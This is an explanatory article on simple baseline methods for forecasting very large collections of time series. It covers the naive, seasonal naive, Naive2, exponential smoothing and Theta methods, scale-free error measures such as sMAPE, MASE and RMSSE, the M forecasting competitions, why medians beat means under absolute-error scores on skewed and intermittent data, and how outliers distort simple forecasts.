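# Simple robust baselines for forecasting very large numbers of time series, and how hard they are to beat

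## Which simple rules serve as baselines, and how are forecasts of many series scored?

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the daily sales of a product in one shop, the monthly passengers of an airline, or the hourly views of a web page. Forecasting it means estimating its next values, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead that a forecast reaches. Statisticians developed many of the standard methods for an analyst with a handful of series and the time to study a plot of each. A large retailer or website operator may instead need new forecasts every day for hundreds of thousands of series, and a program has to produce all of them. The natural first attempt is a simple rule that requires no study of the series, such as repeating the last value or taking an average. Forecasters call such a rule a baseline or benchmark method when they use it as the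 standard for judging other methods.

The most obvious effect of scale is that nobody inspects each series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, describe their entry to M4, a 2018 contest with 100,000 series. Doing so would have taken too long, so they plotted the distribution of summary statistics over the whole collection.

The series are also messy. Those in M4 ranged from 13 yearly observations to almost ten thousand daily ones, although its organisers excluded series with gaps and intermittent series (those with many zeros). Business data are messier. In *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) examined six contests on Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems for prize money. In four of them, more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree, although this counts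 gaps they had filled with zeros. In the other two, the share was 26% for Wikipedia page views and 16% for weekly department sales at Walmart. Some contests also asked for forecasts of series with no history, for which Bojer and Meldgaard used the mean at the next level of the hierarchy.

Gaps in a series affect the choice of method. Bojer and Meldgaard point out that repeating an old value works on a series with gaps, while the more refined smoothing methods described below need a complete series. Those methods therefore need a routine to fill the gaps, and that routine also runs without human supervision.

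One very large error can change which method has the lower average error. Suppose a method has an error of 1 on 99,999 series and an error of 100,000 on the last one. Its average error is about 2, so it loses to a method with an error of 1.5 on every series. Extrapolating a trend from a few odd observations can cause such an error. However, Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, re-ran the ten best M4 methods series by series and found that on the hardest series the ten mostly missed together, with nearly identical errors.

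### The rules

Here y(t) is the value at time t, T is the time of the last observation, F(T+h) is the forecast h steps ahead, and m is the number of periods in a season (12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, 7 for daily data with a weekly one).

The naive forecast sets every future value equal to the last observed one:

F(T+h) = y(T)

The last-value rule requires no estimation and is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous value plus an unpredictable step. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that on a seasonal series it always lags behind the pattern. The historical mean, [y(1) + … + y(T)] / T, smooths the pattern away, so its forecast is too low in the high season and too high in the low one. The historical median, the middle value when the observations are sorted, gives an equally flat forecast.

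The seasonal naive forecast copies the last season:

F(T+h) = y(T+h−m), for h up to m, and the same m values again after that

It follows a strong seasonal pattern without any fitting, at the price of copying last season's accidents too.

Naive2 is the naive forecast applied after removing seasonality. It begins with a test, for which Castle and colleagues give the formula. Let r(k) be the autocorrelation at lag k, meaning the correlation of the series with itself k steps earlier. The program computes

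R = T × r(m)² / (1 + 2 × [r(1)² + … + r(m−1)²])

and treats the series as seasonal if R exceeds about 2.71, the 10% critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It then divides each observation by a centred moving average that spans one full season, averages these ratios for each month or quarter, and rescales the averages so that their mean is 1. Dividing the series by these seasonal factors gives the seasonally adjusted series. The forecast is the last adjusted value, multiplied by the factor for each coming period. If R is too small, Naive2 is simply the naive forecast.

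The test assumes no correlation at shorter lags, but most M4 series are highly persistent, so Castle and colleagues conclude that it finds seasonality too often. It flagged fewer series as seasonal when they applied it to changes in the logarithm of each series.

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods that forecast from weighted averages of past values, with weights that shrink with age. In simple exponential smoothing the program keeps one number per series, the level L, and corrects it by a fraction α of each new error:

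L(t) = L(t−1) + α × [y(t) − L(t−1)], and F(T+h) = L(T)

When this formula is applied repeatedly, the observation i steps back gets a weight of α(1−α)^i. The result is the naive forecast when α = 1, while the level stays at its starting value when α = 0. That starting value may be the first observation or an average of the first few. Software normally picks the α that would have forecast the past best. For product demand, values up to about 0.2 typically work well, according to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*. The method needs very little storage because each update uses only the old level and the new observation.

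Holt's method adds a trend B, with its own smoothing parameter β:

L(t) = α × y(t) + (1−α) × [L(t−1) + B(t−1)]

B(t) = β × [L(t) − L(t−1)] + (1−β) × B(t−1)

F(T+h) = L(T) + h × B(T)

The trend then runs on forever, which is seldom how sales behave. Damped-trend smoothing shrinks it by a factor φ, a little below 1, at each step, both in the updating and in the forecast:

F(T+h) = L(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × B(T)

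If a series has a level of 24 and a trend of 0.5 per step, Holt's forecast for twenty steps ahead is 34. With φ = 0.9, the damped-trend forecast is just under 28, and it can never exceed 28.5 however far ahead it goes. M4 used the plain average of simple, Holt and damped-trend smoothing, called Comb, as a benchmark. A later section covers why averaging methods helps.

The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos proposed in 2000, also restrains the trend, but more crudely. It fits a straight line to the whole series by least squares, subtracts a trend with half that line's slope from the data, applies simple exponential smoothing to what remains, and adds the trend back to the forecast. The forecast for h periods ahead is therefore a smoothed level plus h times half the fitted slope. Castle and colleagues, who built a simplified variant to find out why the method does well, call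 the halving arbitrary, but it is consistent with the first general principle they draw from their work, which is to dampen trends.

### One short series

Here is a made-up series: a shop's quarterly sales of a toy over three years, with a peak before Christmas.

- Year 1: 16, 12, 20, 32
- Year 2: 18, 14, 20, 36
- Year 3: 20, 14, 24, 38

The task is to forecast year 4 from these twelve numbers. The naive forecast is 38 for every quarter, since the last observation was the Christmas peak. The mean is 22 and the median is 20. The seasonal naive forecast repeats year 3.

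With only twelve observations, the test statistic R for Naive2 is 2.83, just above the threshold, even though the seasonal pattern is easy to see. The seasonal factors are 0.86, 0.62, 0.94 and 1.57. Dividing the last observation, 38, by 1.57 gives a seasonally adjusted value of 24.2, and multiplying this value by each of the four factors gives the forecasts.

Simple smoothing and Theta can work on the same adjusted series, which begins 18.5, 19.3, 21.2. If smoothing starts at the first value with α = 0.5, the level moves from 18.5 to 18.9, then to 20.1, and ends at 24.1. Theta fits a slope of 0.51 per quarter and adds half of it, 0.25, at each step of the forecast.

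| Rule | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Historical mean | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Historical median | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Seasonal naive | 20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Naive2 | 20.9 | 15.0 | 22.8 | 38.0 |
| Simple smoothing, adjusted series | 20.8 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 37.9 |
| Theta, adjusted series | 21.3 | 15.4 | 23.7 | 39.9 |
| **Actual sales, year 4** | 22 | 16 | 24 | 42 |

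### Measuring the errors

The error of a forecast is the actual value minus the forecast. The mean absolute error is the average of the absolute errors over the horizon. The mean squared error is the average of their squares, which gives large errors more weight. For the seasonal naive forecast the errors are 2, 2, 0 and 4, so the mean absolute error is 2 toys and the mean squared error is 6. The choice of measure affects which forecast scores best, because forecasting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error.

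Neither can be averaged directly across many series. If the shop also sells batteries, in quantities a thousand times larger, an equally good forecast of battery sales is off by 2,000. The average error over both products is then 1,001, and forecasting the toy perfectly would reduce it by 0.1%. Over 100,000 series, the few largest would mostly determine which method has the lowest average error. Changing the unit of one series, say from euros to cents, could also change which method wins. So the scorer first has to divide each error by something that reflects the size of the series.

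Dividing by the actual value gives a percentage error, which is infinite when the actual value is zero. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, uses the average size of forecast and outcome instead:

sMAPE = average over the horizon of 200 × |y − F| / (|y| + |F|)

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) cannot exceed 200%. If actual sales are 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%, so Castle and colleagues warn that it favours forecasting too high. If actual sales are zero, every forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000. A correct forecast of zero gives zero divided by zero, so the scorer must choose a value for that case in advance.

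Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, set out such failures with three real series, among them monthly sales of a lubricant and returns on Disney shares. Several measures then in common use came out infinite or undefined. Their proposal was the mean absolute scaled error, MASE:

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecasts / mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the past data

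The denominator is the error that the seasonal naive method would have made on the known history, or the plain naive method if m = 1. In the toy series, sales in the same quarter of successive years differed by 2 on average, so the seasonal naive forecast for year 4, also off by 2 on average, has a MASE of 1. As Hyndman and Koehler explain, a MASE of 2 under naive scaling means errors twice the size of the naive method's past one-step errors. Forecasting several steps ahead is harder than forecasting one step ahead, so a method can score well above 1 and still beat the naive forecast over the same horizon.

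MASE can also fail, though more rarely. Its denominator is zero if every season in the history is identical, and Castle and colleagues set the score to zero in that case. They also worked out the expected MASE of one-step naive forecasts. It is close to 1 for series whose changes are stable in absolute size, whatever the length of the record. For series whose growth is stable in percentage terms, it rises roughly in proportion to the length of the record, because the small early changes keep the denominator low. Long records of steady percentage growth therefore have more influence on an average MASE than their number suggests.

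M4 ranked its point forecasts by the overall weighted average, OWA, as the organisers' page, University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, confirms. OWA joins the two measures and sets Naive2 as the unit:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

The organisers averaged sMAPE and MASE over all series before dividing. An OWA of 0.9 means errors about 10% smaller than those of Naive2.

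For M5, a 2020 contest on Walmart's daily sales, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, chose the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE:

RMSSE = √(mean squared error of the forecasts / mean of [y(t) − y(t−1)]² over the past data)

The M5 organizers chose squared errors because many of the series were mostly zeros, and an absolute-error score would have favoured forecasts close to zero. Many products also went on sale partway through the record, so the denominator of the scaled error counts only the days after a product's first sale. The final score, WRMSSE, is a sum of the series' scaled errors, weighted by each series' dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data. This weighting was meant to reward accuracy on the series with the highest dollar sales, whereas M4 had weighted every series equally.

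The seven forecasts of toy sales score as follows.

| Rule | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | sMAPE | MASE | OWA | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 14.0 | 238 | 47.5% | 7.00 | 7.39 | 1.41 |
| Historical mean | 7.0 | 110 | 25.7% | 3.50 | 3.84 | 0.96 |
| Historical median | 8.0 | 130 | 30.2% | 4.00 | 4.46 | 1.04 |
| Seasonal naive | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.2% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Naive2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 6.7% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
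| Simple smoothing, adjusted series | 1.9 | 5.3 | 7.0% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Theta, adjusted series | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4% | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Most of the differences in score come from how the rules handle the season. Theta comes first because growth continued in year 4, and a flat year would have favoured other rules. The scaled measures also divide by the errors of different benchmarks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. The same seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 1.00 and an RMSSE of 0.22, because RMSSE compares it with the plain naive method, which does very badly on a series that jumps every Christmas.

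### Held-out data, local and global models, and competitions

The example followed the basic rule of forecast evaluation, which is to judge a method on data not used to build it. A flexible enough model can reproduce any history exactly and still forecast badly. So the evaluator cuts each series at a date called the forecast origin, fits the methods to the earlier values, and holds out the later ones as a test period. Tuning a method's settings requires a separate stretch of data. In M5, entrants first had 1,913 days of sales and could check their forecasts of the next 28 days on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released those 28 days and scored everyone on the 28 that followed.

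Results from a single test period depend partly on luck. Castle and colleagues forecast the yearly M4 series one step ahead from twelve successive origins and found that the ranking of methods changed across origins. A rolling-origin evaluation reduces this dependence by moving the forecast origin forward, forecasting again and averaging the results. It takes more effort, and most large contests have not used it. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, list the single test window among the drawbacks of M5, a contest some of them were involved in.

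Forecasting models for many series can be local or global. A local model is fitted to one series, so applying simple exponential smoothing locally to 100,000 series means estimating 100,000 separate values of α. A global model is fitted to many series at once, with one set of parameters for all of them, an approach also called cross-learning. The forecast for a series with 13 observations can then use information from the other series, and the model can have far more parameters than one short history would support. The naive rules are local in the sense that each forecast uses only the series' own past, but they have no parameters to estimate and so gain nothing from pooling the series.

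Cross-learning requires extra care with held-out data. The M4 series had no dates and covered different periods, so the known history of one series could overlap in time with the hidden future of another. Castle and colleagues saw this misalignment as a problem for any method that links series.

A forecasting competition applies the held-out test to many people's methods. The organisers publish the histories and withhold the outcomes, then score all the submitted forecasts with the same measure. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* limits the term to contests where only the history of the data is available when the forecasts are made. M5 was looser, as it also supplied prices and a calendar of events. Competitions have an advantage over ordinary research papers because entrants cannot see the outcomes or choose the data, the measure or the competing methods.

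The best-known contests are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The table below follows the survey by Makridakis and colleagues, except for the M6 details, which come from *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023). M6 is the latest competition listed by their institute, the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center.

| Competition | Date | Series | Horizon | Main scores |
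|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1981, published 1982 | 1,001 | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months | Percentage and squared errors, average ranks, share of wins |
| M2 | Published 1993 | 29 | 5 quarters or 15 months | Percentage error |
| M3 | Published 2000 | 3,003 | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months | sMAPE |
| Kaggle Web Traffic | 2017 | 145,063 | Up to 65 days | sMAPE |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | From 6 years to 48 hours | OWA |
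| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | 28 days | WRMSSE |
| M6 | 2022–23 | 100 shares and funds | 4 weeks, twelve times over | Ranked probability score, information ratio |

The M5 total consists of 30,490 series for single products in single shops, plus their sums by department, shop, state and other groupings. M2 ran in rounds, with new data and feedback in between. Web Traffic and M6 were live contests, in which the outcomes did not yet exist when entrants submitted their forecasts, so they could not have leaked. In M6, unlike the others, entrants gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in each fifth of the field, and they also chose a portfolio. The ranked probability score measures the squared distance between those probabilities and the outcome, and the information ratio divides the portfolio's return by its variability.

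The contests also supplied different baselines, so beating the baseline means more in some than in others. The academic organisers ran versions of the naive forecast, exponential smoothing and often several stronger methods on the same data; M5 had 24 benchmarks. The companies on Kaggle mostly posted placeholders. The official benchmark for Web Traffic was a forecast of zero views for every page, and the one for a contest on the bakery company Grupo Bimbo's sales was a forecast of seven throughout.

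## Why does a median often forecast better than a mean?

A median often scores better than a mean because many large forecasting contests use some form of absolute error as the score. The median minimises the expected absolute error, whereas the mean minimises the expected squared error.

Let Y be the unknown outcome and F the forecast, and suppose a forecaster raises F by a tiny amount d. The absolute error grows by d if the outcome lies at or below F, and shrinks by d if it lies above. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

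d × [P(Y ≤ F) − P(Y > F)]

Raising the forecast F reduces the expected absolute error while more than half of the probability lies above F, and increases it once more than half lies below. The expected absolute error is therefore smallest at the median. Whether to raise or lower F depends only on how much probability lies on each side, not on how far the outcomes are from F.

For squared errors, let M be the mean of Y. Writing Y − F as (Y − M) + (M − F) and squaring gives

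expected (Y − F)² = variance of Y + (M − F)²

because the cross term averages to zero. The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best choice is F = M.

Suppose next week's sales are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20. The median is 3 and the mean is 6. Forecasting 3 gives an average absolute error of 4.2, against 5.6 for a forecast of 6. The mean is better on average squared error, with 50 against 59 for the median.

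The median and mean of a symmetric distribution are equal. Sales and page views rarely have symmetric distributions, because they cannot fall below zero but occasionally reach many times their usual level.

### Skewed series

The log-normal distribution is a convenient model of such data. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, here with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Half of the logarithms lie below μ, so the median is exp(μ). The mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is larger by a factor of exp(σ²/2). That factor is 1.13 at σ = 0.5, 1.65 at σ = 1 and 3.08 at σ = 1.5. At σ = 1, a forecast equal to the mean is too high 69% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of past values and converting the result back estimates exp(μ), so some forecasters use the median without intending to.

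The best forecast is even lower when accuracy is measured by percentage error. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages |y − F| / y, so an error of 10 units counts ten times as much when the outcome is 10 as when it is 100. Dividing by y weights each outcome by 1/y. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast is therefore the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density. For a log-normal quantity, this weighting lowers the median of the logarithm from μ to μ − σ². The MAPE-optimal forecast is then exp(μ − σ²), which at σ = 1 is 37% of the original median and 22% of the original mean.

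The table gives the expected scores of four constant forecasts of a log-normal quantity with a median of 100 and σ = 1. The third column is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 165 | 272 | 100% |
| 37 (MAPE-optimal) | 132 | 251 | 68% |
| 100 (median) | 113 | 226 | 113% |
| 165 (mean) | 126 | 216 | 197% |

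If all four forecasters knew the distribution perfectly and differed only in which number they reported, the median would still beat the mean by 11% on absolute error. Under MAPE, even a forecast of zero beats the true median, because the error of a zero forecast can never exceed 100%.

The textbook chapter *Error measures* shows that the effect occurs even with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 3 lowers it to 61%, and forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%. This is because a forecast of 3.5 has a 250% error when the roll is one. Businesses still favor this measure. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and at most 10% used the squared error.

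The M4 competition scored forecasts by OWA, which combines MASE and sMAPE. MASE divides the absolute errors on a series by a constant, so the median is still the best forecast for that series. sMAPE depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, and it penalizes an outcome of twice the forecast as much as one of half the forecast. For a log-normal quantity, the best forecast is therefore again the median, exp(μ). M5 used squared errors instead, for which the mean is best. Kolassa (2020) pointed out this dependence on the score in a commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*.

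A forecaster with an excellent model can score worse than a constant forecast by reporting the wrong feature of the model's distribution for the error measure being used. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared several forecasters. A "statistician", who knew the process and each day's variance, forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician was far ahead on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). When the statistician reported each day's median instead, which was about 46% of the mean, the statistician's mean absolute error fell to 0.86.

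### Series with many zeros

If more than half of the outcomes are zero, the median is zero, and forecasting zero everywhere minimises the expected absolute error. Slow-moving products easily meet this condition. A Poisson distribution, the usual model for purchases that occur independently at a steady rate, has a median of zero whenever its mean is below about 0.69 units per period. *Error measures* shows such series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. On average, the first product sells one unit every twenty days and the last sells more than one every two days, but zero is the best forecast for both under absolute error, and so under MASE.

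MAPE is not finite when the actual value is zero, so some software skips those periods. Software that does this treats a forecast of 100 sales on a day with none the same as a forecast of 1,000.

Under sMAPE, a zero forecast of a positive outcome scores the maximum error of 200%, and so does a positive forecast of a zero outcome. Suppose a product has no sales on 40% of days and sales of exactly 10 on the rest, and count a zero forecast of a zero outcome as perfect. Forecasting zero gives an error of 200% on the 60% of days with sales, for an average of 120%. Forecasting the median, 10, gives an error of 200% only on the 40% of days without sales, for an average of 80%. Forecasting the mean, 6, averages 110% because it is wrong every day.

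In this example the choice flips at 50% zeros, just as it does under absolute error. It flips earlier if sales vary on the days when they occur. Let p be the share of zeros and s the average sMAPE of the best positive forecast on days with sales. Forecasting zero then wins if

p > (200 − s) / (400 − s)

with s in percentage points. If s is 0, the threshold is 50%. If sales on those days are log-normal with σ = 1, s is about 70 and the threshold is about 39%. A product that sells on three days out of five can therefore get a better sMAPE from a permanent forecast of zero than from any positive constant, although its median is positive.

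The result also depends on how the scorer treats zero divided by zero. If that case counted as 200%, a zero forecast would always score 200% and could never beat another forecast. Kolassa (2026) lists such properties in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* and concludes that forecasters should not use the measure at all. For example, on sufficiently intermittent counts it leads to a zero forecast, which is typically useless.

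Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, found the same effect in real data. They compared methods on 5,000 spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force, with about one demand per part per year, and included a forecast of always zero as a benchmark. The zero forecast had the lowest mean absolute error, 1.58 units, against 2.90 for the next best method. They explain this with the example of an item that has no demand in nine months out of ten and a demand of 10 in the other. Forecasting the correct average of 1 per month gives a mean absolute error of 1.8, while forecasting zero gives 1.

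The zero forecast also had the lowest root mean squared error on these parts, 5.86 against 6.00. This is consistent with the proof above, because the proof concerns the true mean and a forecaster has only an estimate of it. In the ten-month example, the true mean has a mean squared error of 9 and zero has one of 10. An estimate of the mean that is typically off by more than 1 loses that small advantage, and one demand a year is very little data to estimate it from. Squared error therefore favours the right target on such series, the mean, but zero can still score better than an estimated mean.

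Researchers can avoid part of this problem by simulating very long series. In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) generated 100,000 periods for each of four combinations of demand frequency and size. They compared the zero forecast with simple exponential smoothing and with Croston's method, the standard one for intermittent series, which smooths demand sizes and the gaps between demands separately, then divides the average size by the average gap. The zero forecast had the lowest mean absolute error in three of the four cases and the highest mean squared error in all four.

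Prestwich and colleagues prefer to compare forecasts with the underlying mean demand rather than with individual outcomes. In one of their cases, demand occurs in a fifth of periods and is nearly always a single unit. Croston's forecasts differed from the true mean by 0.03 on average in that case, and the zero forecast by 0.20. With real data, though, the mean must first be estimated. Prestwich and colleagues also assumed that a good measure should rank Croston's method above simple smoothing, and simple smoothing above the zero forecast, so their results cannot show that Croston's method is better. When demand came in streaks, simple smoothing ranked first on squared error, which they counted as a fault in that measure. But the ranking may have been correct, because a method that reacts to the latest demand should do better in the middle of a streak.

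Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, ran a version of this experiment with scaled errors. In each period of their intermittent series, demand has a 30% chance of occurring and averages 5 units when it does, so the mean is 1.5 units and the median is zero. They generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, and forecast the next 12 periods. The table gives the range of each score across the four lengths. Bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, divided by the MASE denominator.

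| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| Mean of the history | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Forecasting zero gave the lowest MASE of all the methods at every length. The other methods included several pretrained neural networks, whose point forecasts were also close to zero. Because of how the series were built, a forecast of zero misses by 1.5 units on average, while a forecast of the true mean misses by about 2.1. Each period was independent of the others, so methods could learn only the general distribution from the past, which makes this case unusually favourable to constant forecasts.

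### What a median forecast costs

The bias column shows the median's drawback. The median of right-skewed sales is below their mean, and the shortfalls accumulate when forecasts are added up. Suppose 1,000 products each have log-normal sales with a median of 100 units and σ = 1. The medians add up to 100,000 units, while expected total sales are about 165,000. A manager who used the medians to plan warehouse space or revenue would be 39% too low, even though each forecast was the best possible under absolute error.

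Computing a separate median for the total does not solve the problem, because the product forecasts then no longer add up to the forecast for the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two products, each with the same skewed distribution and a mean of 2. Each median is 1.678, so the two add up to 3.356. The median of total sales is 3.672 if the products sell independently, 3.420 if their sales tend to rise together, and 3.828 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The mismatch is larger for forecasts that minimise MAPE, which are 0.693 for each product and 2.674 for the total of two independent ones, nearly twice the sum of the product forecasts. The mean of total sales is 4 in every case, equal to the sum of the product means.

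Retailers commonly want the forecasts for individual shops to sum to the forecast for their region, but they often judge those forecasts by absolute or percentage errors. These goals generally conflict unless the distributions are symmetric, and the conflict is especially severe when sales are often zero. For example, if each of 100 independent shops sells 10 units of a product on two days out of five and none on the other days, median daily sales are zero in every shop but about 400 for the whole chain.

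Stock systems suffer more directly. A common rule, which Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, applied to 38 forecasting methods, is to reorder up to the level

S = mean demand × (L + R) + z × σ × √(L + R)

where L is the delivery time, R is the interval between reviews, σ is now the standard deviation of demand per period, and z sets the safety margin. The formula needs a mean. With a median of zero in its place, the first term vanishes and only the safety stock is left to cover all of the expected demand.

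Ebrahim and colleagues measured the damage with a score called periods in stock, which adds up forecast errors as they would accumulate in a stockroom. If a company forecasts zero demand and orders nothing, it is short by one period's average demand after the first period, two after the second and twelve after the twelfth. These shortfalls add up to 78 periods' worth of demand. The zero forecast scored between −91 and −81, where a negative number means a shortage, and the mean of the history scored between −13 and −3.

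Two studies of spare parts suggest that ranking methods by forecast error can be a bad guide to service. Teunter and Duncan found that Croston's method came clearly closer to service targets above 90% on the air force parts than moving averages and simple smoothing did, although its absolute errors were higher. Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 orders at a logistics company, where an order succeeds only if every part in it is available. Across their 38 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of complete orders was −0.555, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to −0.26. The most accurate methods tended to have a neutral or negative bias, while the specialised intermittent methods forecast too much during periods without demand and so kept more parts in stock. However, the share of complete orders ignores the cost of surplus stock, so the negative correlation does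 not prove that the methods with high forecasts were better value.

Supermarket stock depends less closely on forecasts. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that a shop with no stock that has to order in packs of 8 will order one pack whether it expects to sell 4 units or 6. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was twelve. A modest bias may therefore often do no harm, but a forecast of zero gives the shop no reason to order the product until the safety stock runs low.

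### Choosing the target before the score

Gneiting argues that asking people for "a forecast" and then grading it with whatever measure is at hand is not meaningful. In his view, the organiser should either announce the scoring function in advance, so that forecasters can report the number that does best under it, or name the target, such as the mean, and use a score that is consistent for it. A score is consistent for a target if forecasters cannot expect to do better by reporting something other than that target. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

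The decision that depends on the forecast should determine the target, as *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* also argues. A budget needs means, because means add up. A stock level usually needs a high quantile, and the proof at the start of this section shows which one. If each unit left over costs 1 and each unit short costs 9, raising the stock by d costs d when demand is below it and saves 9d when demand is above it. The expected cost and saving balance when demand has a 90% chance of staying within the stock. The median is the right stock level only if both errors cost the same, which is clearly not the case for a slow-moving spare part whose absence grounds an aircraft.

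When a simple median rule beats a complicated model under MASE, the whole reason may be that the model was trained on squared error. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) describes how, for industrial demand, networks trained on squared error forecast too much in periods without demand, while those trained on absolute error miss the bursts. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, switching from the mean to the median of a log-normal distribution lowers the expected absolute error by 3% at σ = 0.5, by 11% at σ = 1 and by 21% at σ = 1.5. If the simple rule beats a model that forecasts the mean by less than this, the result is weak evidence for the rule. A fairer test would have the model report its median as well, as Gneiting's statistician eventually did, or would compare the two under squared error.

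However, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between the measures when it ranked methods by their average performance. This is plausible for series with moderate skew and few zeros, where the mean and the median are close together and most methods estimate roughly the same number. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) tested 24 methods on the records of 1,887 business customers. On intermittent demand, by contrast, the ranking by point forecasts had a correlation of only 0.02 with the ranking by prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability.

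On series that are mostly zeros, a median does well under MASE or sMAPE largely because of how those measures score forecasts, and the all-zero forecast is the clearest example. On strongly skewed series without zeros, the scoring can account for a lead of 10% or 20% over the mean. On roughly symmetric series it accounts for almost nothing, so if a median of past values still beats their mean, the likely reason is that the median is less affected by outliers.

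## How do outliers distort simple methods, and what protects against them?

An outlier is a value far from what the rest of the series suggests. Goodwin, in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, lists strikes, freak weather and promotions among the causes of unusual sales. In web page traffic, the usual cause is a news story. Simple rules differ widely in how long an outlier affects their forecasts.

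Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product every day, then 1,000 on a single day, then 100 a day again. The naive forecast for the next day is 1,000, and from then on it is right. The weekly seasonal naive forecast is right for six days and then predicts 1,000 on the seventh. A mean of the last seven days rises to 229 and stays there until the spike leaves the window. Simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 raises its forecast by 0.3 × 900 to 370, then forecasts 289 and 232 as the excess over 100 shrinks by 30% a day.

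If the shop makes a new forecast every day, the excess adds up to 900 units under all four rules, because each forecast is a weighted average of past values, the weights sum to one, and the spike gets each weight in turn. The rules therefore tie on total absolute error, but those that spread the spike over more forecasts have a lower total squared error. That total is 810,000 for both naive rules, about 143,000 for smoothing and 116,000 for the seven-day mean.

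Over longer horizons, the methods' total errors differ. If the shop forecasts the next 28 days on the evening of the spike, the naive forecast is too high by 25,200 units in total and the smoothing forecast by 7,560. The seven-day mean is too high by 3,600, and so is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the spike four times.

The date of the spike matters as much as its size. ARIMA models are linear models that forecast from past values and past errors. Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found that an outlier did little harm to their point forecasts unless it fell close to the forecast origin. It widened the prediction intervals wherever it fell, because it inflated the estimated variance. If 99 of 100 past errors have a typical size of 10 and the other is 900, the estimated standard deviation is about 90 and the intervals are nine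 times too wide.

### Damage to trends, seasonal factors and smoothing parameters

Rules that estimate more from the data can also turn one spike into a false pattern. If sales are 100 a month for eleven months and 1,000 in the twelfth, a least-squares line through them rises by 35 units a month and reaches 781 a year later. If the spike comes in the first month instead, the line falls and predicts sales of −431. A spike in the sixth month barely tilts the line. After a spike in the last month, the Theta method would add half the false slope, about 17 units a month, to its forecasts. Holt's method with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 would raise its trend from zero to 27 units a month after the same spike and forecast 694 a year ahead. Damping the trend with φ = 0.9 lowers that forecast to 544.

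Errors in seasonal factors last longer. Suppose monthly sales are 100 for four calendar years, except for a single value of 1,000 in the second December. Naive2 averages three ratios for each month, which gives a factor of 2.6 for December and about 0.86 for most other months. It then divides the last observation, an ordinary December value of 100, by 2.6 to get an adjusted value of 39, and forecasts 33 for January. Two years after the spike, the forecasts for every month except December are too low by two thirds.

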